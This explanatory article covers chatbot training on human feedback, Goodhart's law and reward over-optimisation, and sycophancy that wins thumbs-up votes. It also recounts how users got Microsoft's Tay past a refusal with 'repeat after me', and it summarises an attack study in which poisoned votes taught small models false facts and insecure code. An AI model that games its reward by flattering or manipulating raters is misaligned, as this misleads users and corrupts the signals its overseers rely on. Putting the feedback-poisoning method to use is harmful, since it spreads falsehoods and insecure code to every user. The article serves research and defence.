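# Gaming of engagement signals in the training of chatbots, and who is responsible for it

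## How chatbots are trained on people's reactions, and how a proxy metric fails

Companies train chatbots, and choose between versions of them, partly on signals from people: paid raters' judgements, thumbs-up votes, emoji reactions, the length of conversations and places in public rankings. Some of these signals measure engagement, which means how much, how long and how often people use a service. A thumbs-up rate is a proxy metric, a measurable stand-in for a goal nobody can measure directly, such as whether the answer helped. Models, users and companies can all raise the score without achieving the goal. Known cases run from Microsoft's Tay, a Twitter chatbot that users turned abusive in 2016, to the lawsuits and laws of 2026.

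### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot begins as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large pretrained model is given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about governors, executive orders and the calendar. A model that has had further training gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

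The best-known recipe for that further training comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The team then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples, meaning they continued its training on a smaller, more select set of texts, in this case about 13,000 prompts.

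Next the contractors ranked answers. For each prompt they saw between four and nine answers by the model and put them in order, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. On these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its prediction of how well people would rate the answer. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity small, on average, over all the pairs:

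−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the rater preferred, y₂ is the other answer, r is the score, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If one answer scores one point higher than the other, the formula gives a probability of about 73 per cent that a rater will prefer it.

The last step is reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The chatbot answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is a reward signal, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It worked well enough that the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network)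 to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Left alone, reinforcement learning will chase the score wherever it leads, including into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned starting model. The reward for an answer became

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives to it, and β is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose the new model is eight times as likely as the old one to produce some answer. The natural logarithm of 8 is about 2.1, so with β at 0.1 that answer loses about 0.2 points of reward. The average of this logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, and hence the name KL penalty. The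 distance is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the old one would hardly ever have given.

Training has since gained more steps. According to Lambert, developers now fine-tune a model on examples, then train it on preferences, then use reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. He also reports that most implementations of RLHF still used a KL penalty in 2026. Companies now add synthetic data generated from written specifications of how the model should behave. Human feedback still has a central role, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the AI company Anthropic.

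Best-of-N selection is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the chatbot itself unchanged. The program generates N answers to the same prompt, scores them with the reward model and shows the user the highest-scoring one. When N is 1, this is just the starting model. Selection becomes stronger as N rises, and is severe at 1,000. Each reply takes N times the computing, which limits the method's use in products, but researchers like it because they can calculate the KL distance from the starting model with the formula log N − (N − 1)/N. The distance is about 3.6 for 100 candidates and about 5.9 for 1,000.

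### Raters, buttons and behaviour

The results of training depend on whose reactions are used. Paid raters can read an answer slowly, check it and follow written instructions about what to value. Those instructions matter a good deal. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished models. Raters also disagree, and those who worked on InstructGPT chose the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. They had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writer wanted, and they never found out whether the answer worked. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

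User feedback comes from people who have a real need for the chatbot's help. It is explicit when they press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, for example, and implicit when the company infers it from their behavior. OpenAI used thumbs-up data in training a ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025.

A minority of users rate chatbot responses, and each rating records approval at the moment the button is pressed. The most direct evidence of how far that approval can diverge from a person's interests comes from Sharma and colleagues. They sampled more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated, and had a classifier flag those with "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, with value judgements not their own, or with actions at odds with their values. The flagged interactions had a higher share of thumbs-up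 than the average. In a smaller group, the transcript itself contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average where users had adopted a false belief, but well below average where they had acted on the chatbot's script or judgement, probably because those transcripts often included regret. The ratings therefore picked up harm only when the user had noticed it. The data are limited, as the study acknowledges, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

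*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed interpersonal conflicts with a chatbot. Some got sycophantic answers, which told them what they wanted to hear at the expense of truth or their interests. In the study's regressions, sycophancy raised ratings of the answer's quality by about 0.4 points and willingness to use the chatbot again by about 0.5, but lowered willingness to repair the conflict by about 0.5. In this case, both ratings and return visits would be misleading training signals.

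Implicit feedback is far more plentiful, since everyone who uses a chatbot does something. Lambert lists asking for a new version of the answer, closing the tab and typing an angry message. Most behaviour has several explanations. Someone who closes the tab may have given up or got the answer, and a long conversation may be a good one or the fifth attempt to get a simple thing done. *WildReward* (2026), which builds reward models from users' follow-up messages, treats relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. Because users often react badly when a model correctly refuses a dangerous request, *WildReward* also used a second model to review the negative reactions, and it corrected about 572 labels of that sort. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) checks whether users' complaints stem from poor prompts and refusals as well as poor answers, and concludes that such feedback is useful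 for understanding users but noisy as training data.

User reactions are still useful. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that they expose faults which an automatic judge overlooks. For example, only the user knows that a recipe failed, because a rater or a judging model has just the text of the answer.

### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary economics. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

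In a hypothetical example, a company tests two styles of answer, each on 1,000 users. The plain style corrects users' mistakes and admits doubt, while the warm style agrees, reassures and sounds certain.

| | Plain style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | 700 | 600 |
| Thumbs-up from people it helped | 140 | 180 |
| Thumbs-up from people it did not help | 15 | 60 |
| Total thumbs-up | 155 | 240 |

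Within each style, a thumbs-up is a decent sign that the chatbot helped. Under the plain style, 20 per cent of the people it helps press the button, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Under the warm style, the figures are 30 and 15 per cent. An analyst who studied either group alone would correctly conclude that thumbs-up votes track helpfulness. Now the company runs an A/B test, in which users randomly get one version or the other and the company compares their reactions. The warm style gets 240 thumbs-up per thousand users and the plain style gets 155, so the company adopts the warm style, and 100 fewer people in every thousand get help. The votes also become a poorer guide to helpfulness, since about 90 per cent of the plain style's thumbs-up came from people it had helped, compared with 75 per cent of the warm style's.

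Collecting more votes would not fix this. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones at the same task. In the example above, the warm style would keep winning with new users because it really is better at getting thumbs-up.

### The over-optimisation curve

Unlike the A/B test, which chose once between two styles, reinforcement learning and best-of-N choose many times, always in the direction of the proxy. The damage depends on how strongly they optimise for it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the humans and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller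 reward models on most of those labels, optimised against the smaller models, and tracked how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N it followed a simple curve:

true reward = d(a − b·d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the improvement wears off. The starting model counts as zero. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the curve looks like this:

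| Distance d | True reward | Candidates per prompt (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | about 6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | about 150 |
| 3 | 2.1 | about 22,000 |
| 5 | 2.5 | about 200 billion |
| 7 | 2.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 10 | 0 | about 7 × 10⁴³ |

The reward peaks at a/(2b), which is 5, and falls back to zero at a/b, which is 10. At that point the chatbot is no better than when optimisation began, and beyond it the chatbot is worse. But the reward model's own score keeps rising, so a company that watches only that score gets no warning.

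The last column shows that these values of a and b are only illustrative. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 candidates, a distance of about 3.2, so the downturn they saw with best-of-N came well before 5. The formula itself is fairly well supported, because they chose it after seeing data up to 1,000 candidates and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning gave a different curve, d(a − b·log d), with its own values of a and b. It also needed far more KL distance than best-of-N for a comparable effect, so distances under the two methods are not equivalent. Larger reward models withstood more optimisation, as did reward models trained on more data. The KL penalty limited how far the model moved from its starting point, much as ending the training early would, but it did not improve the true reward at any given distance. The researchers warned that this result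 might depend on their settings.

They attribute the downturn to optimisation pushing the chatbot towards kinds of answers that were absent from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model will learn to score longer answers higher, even when they are far longer than readers want.

The experiment captures the gap between a reward model and its judge, but not the gap between the judge's labels and what people really want. This limitation matters for chatbots in use, because the evidence from thumbs-up votes suggests that the second gap can be large too.

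### What later work has changed

Several popular training methods use no separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for answer length, an obvious possible cause of the decline, did not stop it and may have made it worse.

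Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed theoretically in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the effect of the KL penalty depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. If such errors are rare enough ("light-tailed"), loosening the penalty can still bring real gains. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), a model can reach arbitrarily high reward without becoming more useful than the one it started from, even with the penalty. The reward models they tested appeared light-tailed, but future sources of reward may not be.

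*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a softened version of best-of-N that does not always pick the top-scoring answer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a pessimistic rule that discounts high scores for unfamiliar kinds of answer. It reports that performance improves steadily as N grows, whereas with ordinary best-of-N it rises and then falls.

The largest addition, from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, concerns how much improvement a given number of human comparisons can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance that the designers allow. The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so K should grow in line with log M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one invites over-optimisation.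 By the formula, and ignoring constants, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a tenth. They tested the dependence on data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted very closely. For the smallest reward models, though, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

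That study still uses a model as judge. Sharma and colleagues came closer to practice by using a reward model of the kind used for Claude, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and applied best-of-N sampling with up to 32 candidates. Choosing from more candidates neither reduced such answers nor increased them much. This result is less worrying than the thumbs-up data would suggest, but 32 candidates correspond to a distance of only about 1.6 from the original model, so the effect of stronger optimisation remains untested.

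### Three ways to fail, four senses of responsibility

A proxy metric can fail because the model games it. In reward hacking, a model raises its reward without serving the purpose behind the reward. For example, it may give the long, confident, unhelpful answers that Lambert describes, or repeat rare words that a faulty reward model overrates. The model need not intend this, since training reinforces whatever scored well. In feedback gaming, the model gets its reward by influencing the person who gives the feedback. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could.

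People can also game the metric through feedback poisoning, which means giving deliberately false or strategic feedback in order to change a model. Companies can game a public ranking in similar ways. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) includes such adversaries in its account of Goodhart's law, following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

The designer, meaning the people or company that choose the reward signals and their weights, may also pick a poor proxy or misread a good one. This happened in the invented A/B test, where the users voted honestly and no model exploited anything. The same incident can involve more than one of these failures, and they need different remedies. For example, a filter against fake votes would not have helped the company with the warm style.

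Suppose a user of the warm-style chatbot follows a confident wrong answer and loses money. The question "Who is responsible?" has at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) separates them using distinctions that go back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

- **Causing the harm.** The answer contributed, and so did the company's choice of style, and so in a small way did the 240 people who pressed thumbs-up.
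- **Deserving blame.** This takes more than causation. The voters had no reason to foresee the loss, while a manager who had seen the figures for people helped and ignored them would be in a different position.
- **Owing compensation in law.** Courts and statutes settle this, and they may make a company pay even where no individual behaved badly.
- **Having a duty to prevent it.** Somebody's job may have included checking that thumbs-up votes still tracked help. The platform, meaning the operator of the service that collects the feedback, may have such a duty as well, and is often the same company as the designer.

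The four senses of responsibility are only loosely connected. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats causing a harm as necessary for both blame and legal liability, but sufficient for neither. *What's my role?* (2024) allows an exception for vicarious responsibility, where one party answers for another without having contributed to the harm. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) cites a declaration that adds a fifth sense, the trustworthiness of a person or organisation, which is more a judgement of character than a way to divide up responsibility for a particular harm. The alleged responsibility gap, in which a learning machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be blamed, is a claim about blame. Even if nobody could fairly be blamed for the user's lost money, the company might still owe the money and might have had a duty to check.

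## Microsoft's Tay and the users who turned it abusive

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. It took Tay offline within a day because the bot was posting racist and sexist abuse, much of which users had deliberately provoked. Since Tay was supposed to learn from its users, the episode is a test case for the alleged responsibility gap.

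### A day on Twitter

Microsoft's research and Bing teams built Tay to study how people talk online, and gave it the manner of a flippant 19-year-old. Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016) quotes Tay's website, according to which the bot was meant for Americans aged 18 to 24. Tay drew mainly on anonymised public data, and staff, including improvisational comedians, wrote further material. Microsoft also wanted Tay to learn from whatever people typed, and promised on the site that "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets." Microsoft did not say which AI techniques it had used, as Fortune (2016) noted on the day of the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether Tay had a reward signal.

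The trouble began with a game in which Tay would repeat whatever a user wrote after "repeat after me". BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* follows one user who first tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark. Tay replied that it did not comment on such things, so the user turned to the game. Users also tried a picture of Hitler on another feature, which circled a face in a photograph and added a caption. Word spread on the message boards 4chan and 8chan, and more people joined in once they saw that they could make the bot post almost anything.

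Within hours Tay had denied the Holocaust, endorsed genocide and insulted Zoe Quinn, a game developer who was already a target of online abuse. By 24 March it had more than 50,000 Twitter followers and had sent over 96,000 tweets, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016). Microsoft deleted many of the worst tweets. About a week later it accidentally switched Tay back on, the bot spammed its followers, and Microsoft hid the account from the public.

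### What it learned and what it repeated

An offensive tweet from Tay could have come about in at least three ways, only one of which involves learning from that day's users. The usual account is that Twitter users taught Tay to be racist. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), for example, describes a program that developed its conversation by analysing and incorporating the language of the tweets it received.

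Many of Tay's most notorious tweets repeated what a user had told it to say. Getting the bot to repeat a slur by typing it after "repeat after me" is feedback poisoning only if it changes what the bot says to other people.

Tay also posted offensive tweets that did not repeat a user's words. When MIT Technology Review's reporter teased it for failing to say whether it preferred Katy Perry's music to Taylor Swift's, it replied with a tweet about Swift and rape. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* attributes such replies to patterns and associations in Tay's data, and cautions against reading them as the views of a neo-Nazi. Those associations might equally have come from users on 23 March or from the public data that Microsoft collected before the launch.

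To show that Tay learned from users, someone would need to find a phrase that one group fed it and that it later used, unprompted, in replies to other people. Microsoft presumably had the logs, but it has not published such an analysis. PCWorld reported a common belief that Tay also learned the phrases it repeated, and noted that Microsoft had not explained how the attack worked. The security blog flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* claims that Tay did hardly any learning that users could have corrupted. It describes "repeat after me" as a scripted rule left over from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library, and says that better quality control would have removed it. Microsoft has not confirmed this. If it is true, the best-known tweets came from an ordinary software fault, and questions about who is to blame for learned behaviour do not apply to them.

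### An attack, and an oversight

Microsoft first pointed to the users, telling the press that some of Tay's replies were inappropriate and "indicative of the types of interactions some people are having with it". On 25 March Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, published a longer statement called "Learning from Tay's introduction". He blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He also wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", and added, "We take full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time."

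These two positions are compatible. The attackers helped cause the tweets and can deserve blame for them, while Microsoft had a duty to prevent foreseeable abuse and admitted that it had fallen short. But its admission covers only one missed method of attack, not the decision to let a bot learn from strangers in public.

Accounts of Microsoft's precautions differ. Lee said that his colleagues had built "a lot of filtering", run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. Sources at Microsoft told BuzzFeed News that Tay had some filters for vulgarity. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, wrote that the company had apparently not filtered specific terms such as racist labels. He quoted the AI specialist Azeem Azhar, who thought a blacklist of words would have been easy to make and that staff could have checked the bot's replies by hand for the first few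 days. Both accounts may be right, because a filter for vulgarity would not catch a politely worded sentence praising Hitler.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias wrote *The responsibility gap* (2004) more than a decade before Tay, and his examples included lifts, Mars rovers and Sony's robot dog. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and have control, meaning that they can choose freely between alternatives on the basis of those facts.
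2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manual sets out what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it answers for the result. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while in use. Nobody can read off what a neural network has stored, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors.
4. The maker and the operator therefore cannot predict or control what it will do in a given situation.
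5. So it would be unjust to hold either of them responsible for that behaviour.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias considers the reply that the manufacturer knows the error rate, but rejects it because a statistic is no guarantee against any particular error.

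Matthias also needs the premise that society cannot do without learning machines, because otherwise the manufacturer could have sold a lift that does not learn. He says this of planetary exploration, traffic control and medical diagnosis, where simpler programs cannot do the job. In a footnote, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning lift without properly advertising the dangers.

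Matthias's argument fits Tay badly. Nobody needed a chatbot that imitated a teenager, so Microsoft could have kept it private, or frozen its learning before release, without much harm to anyone. Matthias also describes a machine's surroundings as an influence its designer cannot control. In his examples that influence is terrain or office traffic, which nobody can blame, but Tay's surroundings included people who knew what they were doing. The argument fits best where Tay's output surprised everyone, as with the tweet about Taylor Swift.

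### Was the abuse foreseeable?

Three computer ethicists, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), reply most directly in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They accept much of premise 3, agreeing that software that learns will always be open to this sort of manipulation and that even competent developers cannot understand it as they understand fixed code. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that developers who know they cannot predict a program have a reason not to release it to the public. If the developers release it anyway, they argue, their ignorance is itself an ethical lapse. Microsoft's developers may not have anticipated this particular attack, but they should have expected Tay to behave in ways they had not predicted.

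Taken alone, this principle is too strong. Under it, the makers of any learning system that surprised them would be at fault, however carefully they had tested it, and the paper comes close to inferring recklessness from surprise alone. What happened to earlier bots is better evidence. Thailand banned the chatbot SimSimi in 2012 after users taught it to swear and to criticise politicians. In 2015 the news site Gawker tricked a Coca-Cola bot into tweeting excerpts from *Mein Kampf*, as Ingram recalls. Microsoft had run similar bots in China and Japan without such trouble, which makes its confidence understandable. But that experience was a poor guide to English-language Twitter, where people had already abused a corporate bot in much the same way.

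Miller and colleagues call for controlled conditions in which the developer chooses what the bot learns from, outside review of the kind that universities require for experiments on people, openness about what remains unknown about the system, and much longer testing. They also argue that Microsoft should at least have had people monitor the bot for its first 24 hours, and that this would have kept the public from seeing any of the offensive tweets. But Tay sent 96,000 tweets in a day, or about 67 a minute, so checking each one first would have required a large staff or a far slower bot. Azhar accepted that replies would be slower. The more important decision was whether to launch at that scale, and Microsoft had complete control over it.

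In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann argue against requiring control for moral responsibility. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who knows she may have a seizure but drives anyway, then has one and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the crash, yet most people would hold her responsible because she knowingly took the risk. In their view, a person is responsible if they helped cause the harm, made a considered decision, and knew or should have known what might follow. People who deploy a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon can meet all three conditions even if they cannot steer it.

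Matthias could answer that the driver had control when she got into the car. That is true, but it supports his critics, because Microsoft had the same kind of control over Tay's launch. They still disagree about how specific the maker's foresight has to be. Matthias asks whether the maker could predict this behaviour in this situation, which it nearly always could not, while Lauwaert and Oimann ask whether it could foresee this kind of harm. Hate speech is one of the most obvious harms to expect from a bot that repeats what strangers type.

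Lauwaert and Oimann's test seems fairer because it matches how people judge risk elsewhere. A firm that stores fireworks badly cannot predict which one will go off, but people still hold it responsible. The test narrows the responsibility gap, though Lauwaert and Oimann acknowledge that one may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. That could happen with a learning system that fails in a new way, but it did not happen with Tay.

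### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Blame can also be hard to assign when many people are involved. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this older problem of "many hands" to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Teams and companies build software together from parts made by others, and the person whose action triggers a failure is often not the one who made the important decision. She thought the habit of treating bugs as inevitable made matters worse, because people soon stop answering for faults that everyone expects. Matthias's claim that learning machines must make errors encourages the same habit.

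Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish this problem from the responsibility gap. Their example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had given the captain no warning lights. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how responsible each of them was. In a true responsibility gap, investigators would find nobody responsible, however good their investigation.

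Tay looks much more like the ferry. Engineers built the repeating game, testers missed it, managers approved a public launch, and hundreds or perhaps thousands of users turned the chatbot abusive. An inquiry with access to Microsoft's records could find out who had warned of the risk of abuse and who had overruled them. Miller and colleagues list some facts about the company that outsiders do not know, including whether the developers were aware of the vulnerability before the release, how closely anyone was watching, and whether Microsoft removed Tay because of the tweets or because of the outcry.

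The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes the opposite danger, that somebody is blamed who does not deserve it. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to an accident takes the blame for it, despite having had little control, and this protects the technical system and its makers. Her cases include the crew of Air France flight 447, who had to take over suddenly when the autopilot disconnected and whose mistakes then dominated accounts of the crash.

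Tay's attackers were not a crumple zone in this sense, since they got the result they wanted. An employee assigned to watch 67 tweets a minute would have been one, and so would ordinary users if a company blamed them for teaching its chatbot bad habits when they had only been talking to it. Companies facing lawsuits over their chatbots have since pointed to users' own conduct, and Elish's idea is a reason to ask how much those users could see and control.

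### Attackers, jokers and honest raters

Lauwaert and Oimann's three conditions also apply to the users. The organised attackers easily meet them: they contributed to the tweets, they chose to, and they knew what Tay would post because they had written it themselves. They deserve blame for abuse that reached real people such as Quinn. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether they also corrupted the model, so it is unclear whether they deserve blame for that. Blaming the users does not make Microsoft less responsible. The company should have expected the attack, so both parties are at fault.

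The people who joined in for a laugh are harder to judge. Each added perhaps one tweet to 96,000, and many may have wanted only a screenshot. But they could see what would appear in public, and Microsoft had advertised that chatting would change the bot, so they could hardly claim complete ignorance. They seem to deserve some blame for the offensive post and less for any lasting effect on Tay. Motive also matters. Gawker's trick on Coca-Cola embarrassed a company and exposed a weakness, and a researcher who probes a bot to report its faults does something useful, although the researcher's input could do as much damage to a live learning system as the same input from a malicious user.

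Users who rate sincerely but badly do not appear in the Tay story, since nobody has described Tay as having a rating button, but they matter far more for later chatbots. Like the voters in the invented A/B test, users who press thumbs-up on a flattering but wrong answer usually fail the test of knowledge, because they don't know what their votes will do. They also have no duty to find out, since they never agreed to follow rating instructions as a paid rater does. Responsibility for these errors falls mainly on the designer, who decided to treat the click as a measure of quality and is the only party able to see the votes in bulk.

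### BlenderBot 3 and 3x

Six years after Tay, Meta tried to build a chatbot that could learn from the public without learning from trolls. It put BlenderBot 3 online for adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could mark each message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for disliking it. Meta collected the conversations and trained on them later, so no user could change the bot over the course of a day, as people believed Tay's users had done. Unlike Tay's users, BlenderBot 3's users also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose.

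The bot still produced offensive replies, and journalists soon published examples. Meta reported after a few days that users had flagged 0.11 per cent of its messages as inappropriate. The true share was probably higher, because someone who has worked to get an offensive reply has little reason to flag it.

Meta's researchers described their defence in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). One strange label is weak evidence of bad faith, because honest people make mistakes and so do the models that check them. The researchers therefore judged the user as well as the message. They trained a model on other users' labels, had it predict the labels a given user should have chosen, and counted how often that user's labels differed. Users whose labels differed too often lost influence over training.

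To see why this helps, suppose the checking model is right 80 per cent of the time. It will disagree with a perfectly honest user on about 4 labels out of 20, and with a troll who reverses every label on about 16. The two are easy to tell apart after 20 labels, though not from a single disagreement. The researchers tested several methods on a benchmark with simulated helpers and trolls. Methods that used each person's whole record generally beat those that checked examples one at a time, and the results were similar on real conversations from the public deployment.

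Meta then trained a successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from the public, and described it in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Human evaluators rated about 94 per cent of its responses as good, against about 85 per cent for BlenderBot 3, and it also gave safer answers to provocative messages. This is decent evidence that a company can improve a chatbot by training it on conversations with the public. It is weaker evidence that the troll filter helped, because the filtering was not the only difference between the two models.

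The method needs several labels from each person, so it can have little evidence against an attacker who uses many new accounts or one who behaves honestly most of the time. Poisoned votes remain a concern for current models. The method may also discount honest users with unusual views, since it measures disagreement with other users. It offers no protection when most people sincerely make the same mistake. For example, if most users give flattery a thumbs-up, a user who objects will look like a troll.

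## Changing a model through its feedback buttons

A user who votes honestly most of the time might get past a filter like Meta's while also casting a few hundred false votes on one obscure subject. If the company trains its chatbot on those votes, the chatbot might start giving the false answer to everyone. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025, since revised), by researchers at MIT and IBM, tested whether one ordinary user can change a model for all its users with only prompts and votes. The answer was a qualified yes, on small models and simulated data.

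### Reinforcing an answer the model already gives

Most earlier studies of poisoning let the attacker write training examples. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker chooses the question and the vote, but the model writes the answer. An attacker who wants a false claim in the training data must first get the model to produce it.

Votes can therefore work only if the model sometimes gives the false answer, since otherwise the attacker has nothing to approve. They also have no effect if the model already gives that answer every time. Hillel and colleagues found prompts that produced the false answer in 47 and 68 per cent of replies from the two small models they used, and in 43 per cent of replies from OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5, which they did not train. Greater capability therefore gave no real protection at this first step.

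The main training method, called KTO, learns from single votes. For each answer it tries to make this quantity small:

1 − σ( f · β · [ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − z ] )

Here f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and z is the model's average drift from its starting point. The other symbols mean the same as in the KL penalty formula. Whether or not the answer is true, the quantity shrinks after a thumbs-up as the answer becomes more probable than it was in the starting model, and after a thumbs-down as it becomes less probable.

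The effect of training depends heavily on how often the model already gave a false answer. Suppose training multiplies the odds of that answer by 20. A model that gave it once in 20 replies will now give it about half the time, while a model that gave it once in a million will now give it about once in 50,000.

The attacker also needs training on their contrived prompts to affect the model's answers to other people's ordinary questions. This can happen because the model uses the same parameters to answer every question, so training on one wording also shifts its answers to similar wordings.

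### An invented animal, false news and insecure code

Hillel and colleagues mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on another model of similar size. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. The rest came from a public dataset of ordinary requests and rated answers, which stood in for honest users. They tried to teach the model that an invented animal called a wag exists and that false financial headlines were true, such as one reporting a 9 per cent fall in the S&P 500 share index. They also tried to teach it to write code that skips a routine check that a website is genuine, which can let a criminal intercept the data.

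| What the votes favoured | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | no effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 81% | no effect |
| Insecure code | not given | 53% | 60% |

Each multiple-choice question had two options, so guessing would produce the false answer half the time. On questions about the invented animal, the votes took the model from nearly always right to no better than guessing. The 65 per cent figure comes from attack prompts closer to the questions other users would ask.

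However, people rarely give a chatbot two options, and the attack mostly failed on open questions. Even with 2,000 poisoned examples, ten times the standard number, the model answered open questions about the animal and the news much as before. In a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples, 16 per cent of its answers were false, but those examples made up half of the training set, and no single user is likely to supply half of a company's feedback.

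Insecure code was the exception. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because the model could already write the request both ways, so the votes only had to make it favour one, whereas introducing a new animal meant overriding what it had already learned. This is the most worrying of the three results, but the paper does not give the rate of insecure code before the attack, so the size of the effect is unknown.

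The second training method, DPO, uses pairs of answers instead. For DPO, the paper reports an effect of 11 per cent on multiple choice and 5 per cent on open questions. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to the effect under KTO and conclude that the weakness does not depend on the method. The figures fit better with a weakness shared by both methods but much smaller under DPO.

### What someone inside the company could do

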